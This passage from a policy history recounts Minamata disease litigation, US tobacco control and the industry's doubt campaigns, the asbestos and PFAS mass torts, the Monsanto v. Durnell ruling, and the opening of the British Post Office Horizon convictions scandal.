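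Thousands more people then applied. A 2009 relief law offered 2.1 million yen to people with numbness, but only if they had lived in designated areas during a set period. In September 2023 the Osaka District Court found that all 128 plaintiffs, whom the scheme had left out, had the disease. The state appealed, and the journalist 河野 (2023) reports in *国が控訴｢水俣病訴訟｣本質は食中毒事件の新見解* that the environment ministry called the judgment unscientific. But in March 2024 the Kumamoto District Court rejected a similar claim by 144 people. It accepted that 25 of them had the disease but ruled that they had sued too late.

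By the end of March 2026, about 33,000 people in Kumamoto and Kagoshima prefectures had applied for certification, according to MGR Online's *70 ปี โรคมินามาตะ บาดแผลพิษปรอทในญี่ปุ่นที่ยังไม่สิ้นสุด* (2026), a Thai version of a Kyodo report. Officials had certified 2,284, or about 7%, and more than 1,000 were still waiting. On 1 October, the local newspaper 埼玉新聞 reported in *７４歳男性の水俣病患者認定命じる* (2026) that a court had ordered the certification of a 74-year-old man. On 20 October, the Tokyo High Court was still hearing the appeal of a later group of Niigata victims, according to *水俣被害者 救済早く* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the Communist Party's newspaper.

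Opposition legislators have tried to widen relief for victims through new laws. 日本時事新聞's *立憲、水俣病被害者救済の新法案を了承* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Democratic Party approved a new bill on 19 November. The party's earlier bills, from June 2025 and July 2026, both lapsed before parliament finished considering them.

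## Tobacco control in the United States

Leaded petrol and CFCs harmed people who had no say, whereas smokers bought their cigarettes and often enjoyed them. Smithsonian magazine's *When the US Surgeon General Shocked Americans by Announcing That Smoking Kills* reports that in every Gallup survey from 1941 to 1974, at least four in ten Americans said they had smoked in the past week. A politician who attacked cigarettes in those years therefore attacked a habit of many voters as well as a rich industry.

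### Proof, and the campaign against it

Lung cancer was rare before 1900 and became common a few decades after machines made cigarettes cheap. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Both found more smokers among the lung cancer patients. But sick people may remember their habits differently, so researchers turned to cohort studies, which record healthy people's habits and then track who dies. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific agreement to 1954 and reports that smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying of lung cancer by 40.

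The American Cancer Society, a charity, ran the largest American study, which followed 187,766 men. *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, by the sociologist Constance Nathanson (1999), describes how its volunteers did the fieldwork. The study's director thought only an institution like the society could have carried it out. Ordinary people therefore helped produce the proof, though scientists designed the study.

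The British statistician Ronald Fisher objected that an inherited trait might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that if smokers got lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers and smoking itself were harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. A trait only three times as common could at most triple their rate, and nobody had found one that was nine times as common.

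In 1952 *Reader's Digest* warned its millions of readers about smoking in an article called "Cancer by the Carton". In December 1953 the heads of the main tobacco companies met John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. In January 1954 they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put customers' health first and to pay for research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced them that it was better to fund science and use it to sow doubt than to shun it. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee for this purpose.

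The historian Allan Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the plan depended on giving academic scientists financial ties to the tobacco industry. The companies only needed the argument about smoking to seem open, because that gave smokers a reason to continue and legislators a reason to wait. But the Cancer Society and British public funders had their own money, so the tobacco industry never controlled the research as the lead industry had when it funded Robert Kehoe. The campaign could delay action but could not keep researchers from proving the harm.

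### The report of 1964

Americans smoked a record 523 billion cigarettes in 1963, according to The Pump Handle's *Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health* (2012). The historian Robert Proctor estimates in *Golden Holocaust* (2011) that cigarettes cause about one death for every million smoked, usually decades later. At that rate, the cigarettes smoked in 1963 would eventually kill about half a million people.

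The tobacco industry had been free to veto members of the Surgeon General's advisory committee, which collected no new data. On 11 January 1964 the committee reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action", without saying what that should be. Consumption dipped that year and then recovered. It fell again between 1968 and 1970, but its lasting decline began only after 1973.

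The dip in smoking from 1968 to 1970 coincided with anti-smoking advertisements on television. In 1967 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, had persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to require broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give time to the case against smoking as well. When Congress banned cigarette commercials from the air in 1971, most of the free anti-smoking advertisements disappeared too, and smoking rose again for a while.

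The Surgeon General's 1964 report had a clearer effect on what people believed. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites Gallup surveys in which 44% of Americans in 1958, and 78% in 1968, said that smoking caused cancer. Harvard Health's *Surgeon General's 1964 report* cites an estimate that the decline in smoking since then had prevented 8 million deaths by 2014. That figure includes the effects of fifty years of taxes, bans and lawsuits, so it can't be attributed to the report alone.

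Nathanson notes that there was no grassroots movement against smoking in 1964. Within a week of the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission moved to require warnings on packets, and some states began to write their own labelling laws. Congress stopped them in 1965 by requiring a mild warning and forbidding states to demand a stronger one. It also kept tobacco out of five laws on consumer products and dangerous substances between 1966 and 1976. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the report. Scientists had put smoking on the agenda, but with so many voters smoking and nobody organised against it, Congress had little reason to do more. But it did require the Surgeon General to report every year, which gave later campaigners a steady supply of evidence.

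### The non-smokers' movement

In early 1971 Clara Gouin, a Maryland woman who had worked in a local environmental group, invited friends to her living room. Her father had died of lung cancer at 57, and her friends complained about smoke in their hair and clothes. They founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP. A local lung association provided space, a duplicating machine and a mailing list. By 1974 the group had 56 American chapters, although Gouin's budget never exceeded $10,000 a year.

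The Cancer Society had treated smoking as each smoker's own decision. GASP argued that non-smokers had a right to clean air, so people who believed in individual liberty could support restrictions. At the time, there was very little evidence that second-hand smoke caused disease. The best-known early study, of the wives of Japanese smokers, appeared in 1981, and the Surgeon General devoted a report to the subject in 1986. The EPA classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in December 1992. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that tactics designed by Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had delayed the agency by two and a half years. The European Environment Agency compares the industry's handling of this research to its campaign of the 1950s.

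The share of Americans who thought smoking endangered non-smokers rose from 46% in 1974 to 81% in 1987. This is one of the few cases in these histories where ordinary people believed in a harm before experts had proved it. But they had mostly noticed irritation, and their guess about disease drew on what scientists had already shown about smokers.

In 1978 a polling company working for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, concluded that the non-smokers' rights movement was the greatest single threat to the industry's survival. In 1981 the economist Kenneth Warner studied the fall in cigarette consumption, allowing for taxes and news coverage. He attributed both the fall and the new restrictions on smoking to a "nonsmoking ethos" that the movement had helped to create. Nathanson accepts this but warns that growing concern about health might have produced both the activists and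 the bans.

GASP's California chapters narrowly lost statewide votes on smoking restrictions in 1978 and 1980. They then turned to city councils, where tobacco companies had less influence, and by 1993 more than 500 American communities had some kind of smoking rule. The companies responded by promoting weak state laws with clauses that stopped towns from going further. *Evidence and argument in policymaking* describes such clauses in Florida and Oregon.

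The companies also tried to create the appearance of public support. Apollonio and Bero (2007), in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*, show that R. J. Reynolds secretly set up a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal regulation. But no real movement of smokers emerged, whereas gun control campaigners faced the National Rifle Association's large and loyal membership. Nathanson considers this a major reason the campaign against smoking went further than the one for gun control. The non-smokers' movement also had a limited social base. Its activists were mostly well educated, restrictions came sooner in wealthier Californian counties, and the main trade union federation opposed federal rules on smoking at work.

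### Whether law led opinion

In November 1988 Californians approved Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack and set aside part of the money for anti-smoking education and research. The tobacco industry spent about $20 million opposing it. In 1994 the state banned smoking in most indoor workplaces, including restaurants, and the ban took effect in bars in 1998.

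| Date | Law | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Congress requires warnings on packets | Belief that smoking causes cancer: 44% in 1958, 78% in 1968 |
| 1973–76 | Arizona and the city of Madison restrict smoking in some public places | 46% in 1974 think smoke endangers non-smokers |
| 1980s | Hundreds of towns restrict smoking | 81% in 1987 think so, but support for a complete restaurant ban never exceeds 23% |
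| 1988 | California raises its tax | 58% of voters approve |
| 1994 | California bans smoking in most workplaces | 71% of voters reject a weaker law sponsored by Philip Morris |
| 2001 | El Paso, Texas, bans smoking in public places | Solid support in a poll a month after the ban begins |

The warning label and the early partial restrictions matched public opinion or slightly lagged it. Complete restaurant bans came well before Gallup found a national majority for them in the mid-2000s. But the towns and states that passed them were not typical. Californians had already voted for the tobacco tax, and they voted down Philip Morris's attempt to weaken the workplace ban.

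El Paso is a useful case because it is one of the poorest large cities in the country. *Clean Indoor Air in El Paso, Texas* (Eischen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2004) describes a coalition that gathered petitions, wrote to the newspaper and met council members. A poll taken after the smoking ban cannot show what residents thought before it, so it does not prove that the ban changed their minds, but it does suggest that passing the ban did the council little political harm.

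*Tribal casinos in California* reports that 15.2% of Californians smoked in 2005, compared with 20.9% of all Americans. The state's programme probably explains part of that gap, but Californians also differ from other Americans in income, education and origin.

### The paralegal, the professor and the research chief

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Louisville, Kentucky, law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. From 1988 he sorted the company's internal papers for use in lawsuits, and he began smuggling copies out under his clothes. His motives were mixed. He was a smoker who had needed heart surgery, and in 1993 he sent papers back with a demand for compensation, which the company treated as extortion. In 1994 he gave copies to lawyers in Mississippi who were preparing a case against the industry, and one of the lawyers later helped him buy a house.

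In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In May *The New York Times* began to report on papers copied from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. On 12 May a box of 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* (1996), the only return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon cigarette. Glantz gave the papers to the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to remove them, but a judge ruled in 1995 that the public should have access, and the state's supreme court rejected the company's appeal. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that July, and the library put the papers online.

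In a July 1963 document, the company's chief lawyer wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Six months later the Surgeon General's committee, which had not seen the company's research, compared smoking to drinking coffee and tea. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), one of the journal articles, traces similar views among company staff from 1962 to 1984. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how lawyers helped choose the scientific projects the industry funded.

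Epidemiologists had shown that cigarettes killed people, but surveys of smokers could not show what the manufacturers knew or whether they had lied about it. In court, a company that knows its product is harmful and denies it is in a much worse position than one that sells it in ignorance. Industry lawyers understood this. A letter quoted in *The Cigarette Papers*, a book about the leak, warned that internal statements could amount to "actual knowledge" of the harm and justify punitive damages.

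Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until it dismissed him in 1993, had signed a confidentiality agreement. He nevertheless told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's chief executive had lied to Congress and that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine. In November 1995 CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Wigand testified in Mississippi's case that month, *The Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS then broadcast the interview. Meanwhile, Brown & Williamson's investigators compiled a long dossier to discredit him.

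Lawyers for the state of Minnesota later obtained millions of pages through discovery, including material on marketing to teenagers. Much of this evidence might therefore have emerged without Williams, but the leak came first, and other lawyers learned from it what to ask for.

### Why the states succeeded where smokers had failed

Smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994 without collecting any damages. Tobacco companies fought every case until the other side ran out of money. They told juries that smokers had accepted a well-known risk while telling the public that the risk was unproven. According to Proctor, the companies paid historians to testify that Americans had long known about the danger.

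The 1965 warning label also helped the tobacco companies. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law barred claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969, though it allowed claims of fraud. The family's lawyers could not afford to continue and dropped the case.

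In 1993 a Mississippi lawyer, Michael Lewis, suggested that the state itself could sue, because it had paid to treat poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nobody could argue that the state had chosen the risk of smoking. Mike Moore, the state's elected attorney general, sued in May 1994, and the governor went to court to stop him. Private law firms took on much of the work in return for a share of any winnings, an arrangement common in mass torts, so Moore did not need the legislature to fund the suit. Minnesota filed its own suit in August 1994.

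The other states brought similar claims. Lewis came up with the legal theory before the documents leaked, but the documents made the companies far more afraid of juries. That fear proved justified in 2000, when a Florida jury ordered them to pay a class of smokers $145 billion. Courts threw out the award in 2006 but let class members rely on several of the jury's findings in their own lawsuits.

### What the settlement did

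Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. A broader deal needed an act of Congress, which the industry and its allies defeated in June 1998. That November the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major companies. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that, with payments tied to cigarette sales. The agreement's advertising limits include bans on cartoons, billboards, transit advertisements and branded merchandise, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation documents*. The companies also had to put their internal documents online, and the library now holds 14 million of them. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the agreement closed three industry research bodies, including the successor to Hill's 1954 committee.

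The companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a packet, from a little over $2. Smokers, rather than shareholders, therefore paid most of the settlement. Economists usually find that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4%, so a rise of about 20% should have reduced them by about 8%. Sales fell by nearly that much, from roughly 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 430 billion in 2000, or 7.5%. But they had already been falling, so the price rise cannot account for all of the drop.

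Critics say the agreement gave states a financial stake in the industry they had sued. Most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking, and some borrowed against future payments, so they had a reason to want cigarette sales to hold up. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. When the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, more than 30 attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond. Nathanson thought smoking had declined because people came to see it as unacceptable, and she worried that attacking companies might distract campaigners from changing habits.

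The federal government acted last. It sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken the racketeering law by misleading the public for decades. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up past profits, but she ordered them to publish corrections, which they delayed with appeals until 2017. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court decided in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress gave it that power in 2009, in a bill that Philip Morris supported. The law lets the agency regulate the ingredients and marketing of cigarettes, but not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine.

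In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked. *Federal cigarette smoking rate dips below 10%* (UW-CTRI, 2026), from a tobacco research centre at the University of Wisconsin, gives 26.5% for 1992 and 9.9% for the latest full federal report. Nearly half of the fall came before the leaks, the state lawsuits and the settlement. *America finally crushed smoking* (Stobbe, 2026) reports a preliminary figure of 9% for 2025 and notes that the Trump administration has eliminated the federal office on smoking and its advertising campaign. Smoking remains most common among the people the movement reached least. *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) reports that Americans with the lowest incomes and the least education smoke at three or more times the general rate.

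## Asbestos and PFAS: reform through lawsuits by the injured

For forty years, smokers lost in court partly because juries thought smokers had accepted a known risk. Manufacturers could not easily claim the same of men who installed asbestos insulation, or of families whose tap water contained a chemical from a Teflon factory. These people brought mass torts, which are civil claims by many people injured by the same product or conduct. Their lawyers exposed the harms and got the companies punished, with little help from elections and often before the responsible agencies acted.

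### How a mass tort works

Few injured people can afford to sue a large manufacturer, so American lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, often a third of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. In a hypothetical case, proving that a chemical causes a disease costs $3 million in experts and document review, however many clients there are, plus $10,000 for each client. Each claim has an even chance of winning $200,000, so the lawyer's fee averages about $33,000 per client. With one client, the lawyer would expect to lose almost $3 million. With 130, the fees would just cover the costs, and with 500 the expected profit would be more than $8 million. The lawyer therefore has a large financial stake in bringing the claimants together, which largely removes Mancur Olson's obstacle to organising.

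Once the suit is under way, the lawyers use discovery to demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. An agency mostly sees the studies a company submits, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also ask for the memos in which managers discussed whether to submit them. The public may not see any of this, because judges often let companies keep the documents confidential and many settlements require silence.

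No court can try thousands of cases one by one. In the federal system, a panel of judges can send related suits to a single judge, who oversees discovery for all of them and picks a few for test trials. Those verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs, but both sides use them to estimate what the remaining claims are worth, and a settlement usually follows. A company that cannot pay, or says it cannot, may file for bankruptcy. The filing halts the lawsuits while a court approves a plan, which in asbestos cases usually sets up a trust to pay present and future victims.

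### Asbestos: the union's records and the company's letters

By 1930 British officials had documented asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, among factory workers, and in 1955 Richard Doll linked asbestos textile work to lung cancer. It was less clear whether insulation installers breathed enough dust to be in danger. Irving Selikoff, a physician who treated asbestos workers at his clinic in Paterson, New Jersey, went to the insulators' union, which kept careful records of its members.

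In 1964 Irving Selikoff and two colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers who had joined the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or the membrane around it, compared with the 6.6 expected from national death rates. Smoking could hardly explain so large a gap, since most American men of that generation also smoked. Scientists had again supplied the proof, but they needed a union that knew who its members were and when they had died.

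Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas shipyards and refineries since 1936. He learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, and doctors later found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Workers' compensation laws generally stop employees from suing their employers, so he sued the insulation manufacturers. He died before the trial. A jury awarded about $79,000, and in 1973 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the verdict. It ruled that a manufacturer must know as much about its product as an expert would, test it, and warn the people who use it. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a commentary by a workers' compensation lawyer, credits *Borel v. Fibreboard* with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation.

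Borel's lawyers had to show only that the companies should have known of the danger. In 1977 lawyers for other workers obtained letters showing that some executives did know. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. In 1949 Johns-Manville's medical director advised against telling workers with early signs of asbestosis about their condition while they could still work.

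Like the leaked tobacco papers, the letters mattered because they gave juries a reason to award punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish the defendant. They came too late to help prove that asbestos killed people. In August 1982 Manville (formerly Johns-Manville) filed for bankruptcy with about 16,500 lawsuits against it. It was still solvent but expected claims of some $2 billion. According to a Cato Institute commentary from the time, the filing froze every lawsuit against the company, and Manville had been campaigning for a federal compensation fund to replace the litigation. The trust that eventually took over the claims opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. By 1995 it was paying 10% of each claim's value, and it later cut that to 5%.

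American asbestos use fell by more than 90% before any general ban, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989. Lawsuits made asbestos ruinously expensive to sell. But in the early 1970s federal agencies had also limited workplace dust and banned spraying asbestos onto buildings, and publicity had discouraged buyers. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the decline.

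### The ban that failed and the ban that survived

In 1989 EPA tried to prevent further illness by ordering a phase-out of nearly all remaining uses of asbestos. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had let the injured sue, struck down most of the order. It ruled that EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the Toxic Substances Control Act then required. The judges also objected to the cost. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over 13 years, at $43–76 million per life. EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical until 2019.

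Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, those uses included filters for making chlorine, gaskets in chemical plants and some vehicle brakes. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reports that the administration dropped that plan three weeks later.

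Industry groups told the Fifth Circuit that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health organisations said it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges. Engelhardt (2026) explained for the panel in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that no challenger had properly shown the kind of harm from the rule that gives standing, meaning the right to sue.

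The ban therefore stands, though the judges never decided whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that this decision could set the agency back as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did. Gelman points out that the ban does not cover asbestos already in older buildings.

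### The farmer, the lawyer and the chemical in the water

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that barely break down in nature. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Wilbur Tennant kept cattle beside a DuPont landfill there, and more than 150 of his animals died. In 1998 he called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Bilott's grandmother had lived in the area, and he took the case.

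Bilott sued DuPont in 1999. A report that DuPont and EPA had commissioned from six vets blamed Tennant for taking poor care of his herd. Bilott then found a letter from DuPont to EPA that mentioned PFOA, a substance he had never heard of. He asked DuPont for everything it had on PFOA. The company refused, and in 2000 a judge ordered it to comply. Bilott received about 110,000 pages, some of them half a century old.

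They showed that DuPont had found PFOA in local drinking water in 1984 but had not told the people who drank it. In 1991 its scientists had set an internal safety limit of one part per billion, and one local water supply contained about three times that. DuPont had also dumped thousands of tonnes of sludge containing PFOA, some of it in the landfill by Tennant's farm. In 1981 it had tested the babies of seven employees exposed to the chemical, and two had eye defects.

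EPA had known very little of this. The 1976 law on toxic substances let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market untested and mostly relied on companies to report signs of danger. In March 2001 Bilott sent the agency a long letter with the evidence. Four years later DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's charge that it had withheld information. In 2000 3M, which made PFOA and a related chemical called PFOS, had already told EPA that it would stop producing them, but the agency learned what had happened around Parkersburg mainly from Bilott.

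### A settlement that paid for the science

Tennant settled his own case in 2001, and Bilott then sued on behalf of everyone whose water contained PFOA. As is common with new chemicals, nobody had studied what long-term exposure did to people. In the 2004 settlement, DuPont agreed to install water filters, pay about $70 million, and fund a panel of three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides.

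Both sides agreed in advance to accept the panel's decision on which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that PFOA more likely than not caused them among these residents. DuPont could not then dispute that PFOA could cause those diseases, though it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. Residents gave up their claims for any disease the panel did not link to PFOA.

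Bilott's side used the settlement money to offer residents $400 each for answering a health questionnaire and giving blood. About 69,000 people took part in little more than a year. By late 2012 the panel had found six probable links:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

It found no probable link to many other conditions, including common ones such as diabetes. Because of a lawsuit, these residents probably knew more about their exposure than any comparable group in the world.

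More than 3,500 people with the listed diseases then sued. In the first test trial, in 2015, a jury awarded $1.6 million to Carla Bartlett, who had survived kidney cancer. Juries in the next two trials to reach a verdict awarded more, including punitive damages. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over its Teflon business, settled the remaining cases for $671 million. In 2023 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion to public water systems across the country, and 3M agreed to pay them at least $10.3 billion over 13 years. Those claims came from water suppliers that faced filtering costs, and the companies admitted no liability.

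The federal government first set limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024, more than 25 years after Tennant's call. It set them at 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS and 10 each for three other PFAS, with a separate rule for mixtures (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). DuPont's 1991 internal limit for PFOA was 250 times the new federal limit.

EPA soon began to retreat. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency said in May 2025 that it would give water suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, and would drop the limits for other PFAS. It asked a federal appeals court to strike down those other limits, but in January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing. EPA formally proposed both changes in May 2026, and neither was final by 21 November.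 But the agency kept a 2024 rule that lets it make polluters clean up PFOA and PFOS. According to National Law Review's *EPA's PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*, that rule became secure when business groups lost in court in August 2026 and did not appeal.

### Whether lawsuits are a good way to make policy

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that litigation is sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal what a regulator would need to know. The Parkersburg documents fit her argument closely. Asbestos fits it less well, because regulators could have acted on the findings Selikoff published years before the letters emerged. The prospect of lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying whether their products cause illness, because the injured have to prove that link and the research could give them evidence.

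In *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), the legal economist Viscusi objects that companies threatened with huge damages accept policies that neither voters nor legislators have debated. The former labour secretary Robert Reich, who is well to Viscusi's left, called some government lawsuits "blatant end-runs around the democratic process", as quoted in the Cato Institute's *Litigative vs Legislative Democracy*. Their complaint is strongest against the tobacco settlement, which in effect raised a tax on smokers. But most asbestos and PFAS plaintiffs sought compensation for their own injuries, which courts have always handled. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* (2026), the political scientist Robert Kagan writes that Congress has deliberately passed laws that let private people enforce regulations by suing. Still, no voter approved the Parkersburg science panel,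 whose findings affected far more people than the plaintiffs.

Cost is a more serious weakness. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that claimants kept about 42 percent of the $70 billion that companies and insurers had spent on asbestos litigation by 2002, so each dollar they received cost about $1.38 to deliver. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth having where regulation and market pressure are fairly strong. Neither was strong for PFOA, which people drank without knowing it was in their water.

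The money also reaches people unevenly. Bartlett's jury awarded her $1.6 million, while the 2017 settlement averaged about $190,000 a person. A neighbour with a disease not on the panel's list could claim nothing for it. All of them were already ill by the time they could sue, too late for a verdict to prevent the harm. The insulators in Selikoff's study had joined their trade more than twenty years before he published.

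### Monsanto v. Durnell

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked one kind of lawsuit over missing pesticide warnings. John Durnell, a Missouri man, blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, and a jury awarded him more than $1 million because Monsanto had not warned him. The justices voted seven to two to overturn the decision upholding that award. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* explains that federal pesticide law forbids states to require labels that differ from the federal ones, and that the Court treated the jury's verdict as such a requirement. The ruling applies at least where EPA has itself assessed the risk, and EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer.

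Monsanto's lawyer had urged the justices not to let "a single Missouri jury second-guess" the agency, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that a cancer warning would not have conflicted with federal law, and that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined her, so the Court did not divide along its usual lines. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar federal labelling laws, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

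The ruling would not have protected the asbestos companies or DuPont, since no agency had approved a warning label for insulation or for Parkersburg's water. Monsanto also had a better case than they did for deferring to the regulator, which had studied glyphosate for decades. But discovery in earlier Roundup suits had uncovered emails suggesting that Monsanto staff helped write a review, published in 2000, that declared glyphosate safe. The journal withdrew the review in 2025. Even when an agency has assessed a risk, it may still depend on evidence the manufacturer has shaped.

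### What the jurors added

Jurors are ordinary people, as lawyers who want to limit their role point out. Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling* reports that a pesticide makers' association complained of "lay juries" overriding EPA after the Supreme Court let an earlier $25 million Roundup verdict stand in 2022. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* also argues that courts make excessive and unpredictable awards and handle uncertain risks badly.

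In these cases, though, jurors decided fairly little of the science. Three epidemiologists had settled what harm PFOA could do before Bartlett's trial began, and judges decide which experts a jury may hear. The jurors mainly judged how the company had behaved, which a lay person may be able to do as well as a toxicologist. Only a few dozen people sat on the juries that decided the first DuPont cases, and thousands of other claims never reached a jury. But the companies settled those claims partly because they feared what the next jury might award. This resembles latent public power, except that the companies feared twelve jurors who would hear weeks of evidence.

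Courts can also compensate victims without jurors, as Japanese judges did for Minamata. American juries mattered mostly because they could award punitive damages large enough to frighten a company like Manville. Lawyers and scientists were more essential, since juries would have had no case to hear without them. Yet some of the people who did most to start and prove these cases had no professional standing. A farmer noticed that his cattle were dying, a union kept track of its members' deaths, and 69,000 residents gave blood samples.

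## The British Post Office convictions

The sub-postmasters who run most of Britain's post offices are self-employed shopkeepers working under contract. Like the families around Parkersburg, they needed a lawsuit to get the records that would prove them right. But they were also fighting earlier court rulings against them, including criminal convictions.

In 1999 the government-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs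 ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 of the roughly 1,000 people prosecuted escaped conviction, and that 236 went to prison. The jump in convictions should have made somebody suspect the software, although it could also have meant that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed.

### How a software fault became a crime

Horizon used the payments staff recorded to calculate how much cash a branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster then counted the till. If a fault inflated the calculated figure, the branch appeared to be short although no money was missing. In October 2015 the sub-postmaster serving Dalmellington in Scotland was recording an £8,000 cash delivery when her screen froze. She kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so she seemed to have lost £24,000. Other faults had similar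 effects when a connection failed or when staff moved stock between two counters.

The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Sub-postmasters could see the totals but not the underlying data, so they could seldom trace the error, and the helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem. To start the next accounting period, they had to declare that the books balanced. Some made up the difference from their savings. Others signed for cash they did not have and hoped the mistake would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. In England and Wales the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, so the supposed victim of the theft also investigated it and chose the charges. It often dropped a theft charge if the accused admitted false accounting, and many admitted it to stay out of prison.

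### Why courts trusted the computer

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone in England who relied on a computer record in court to show that the machine had been working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that in 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable.

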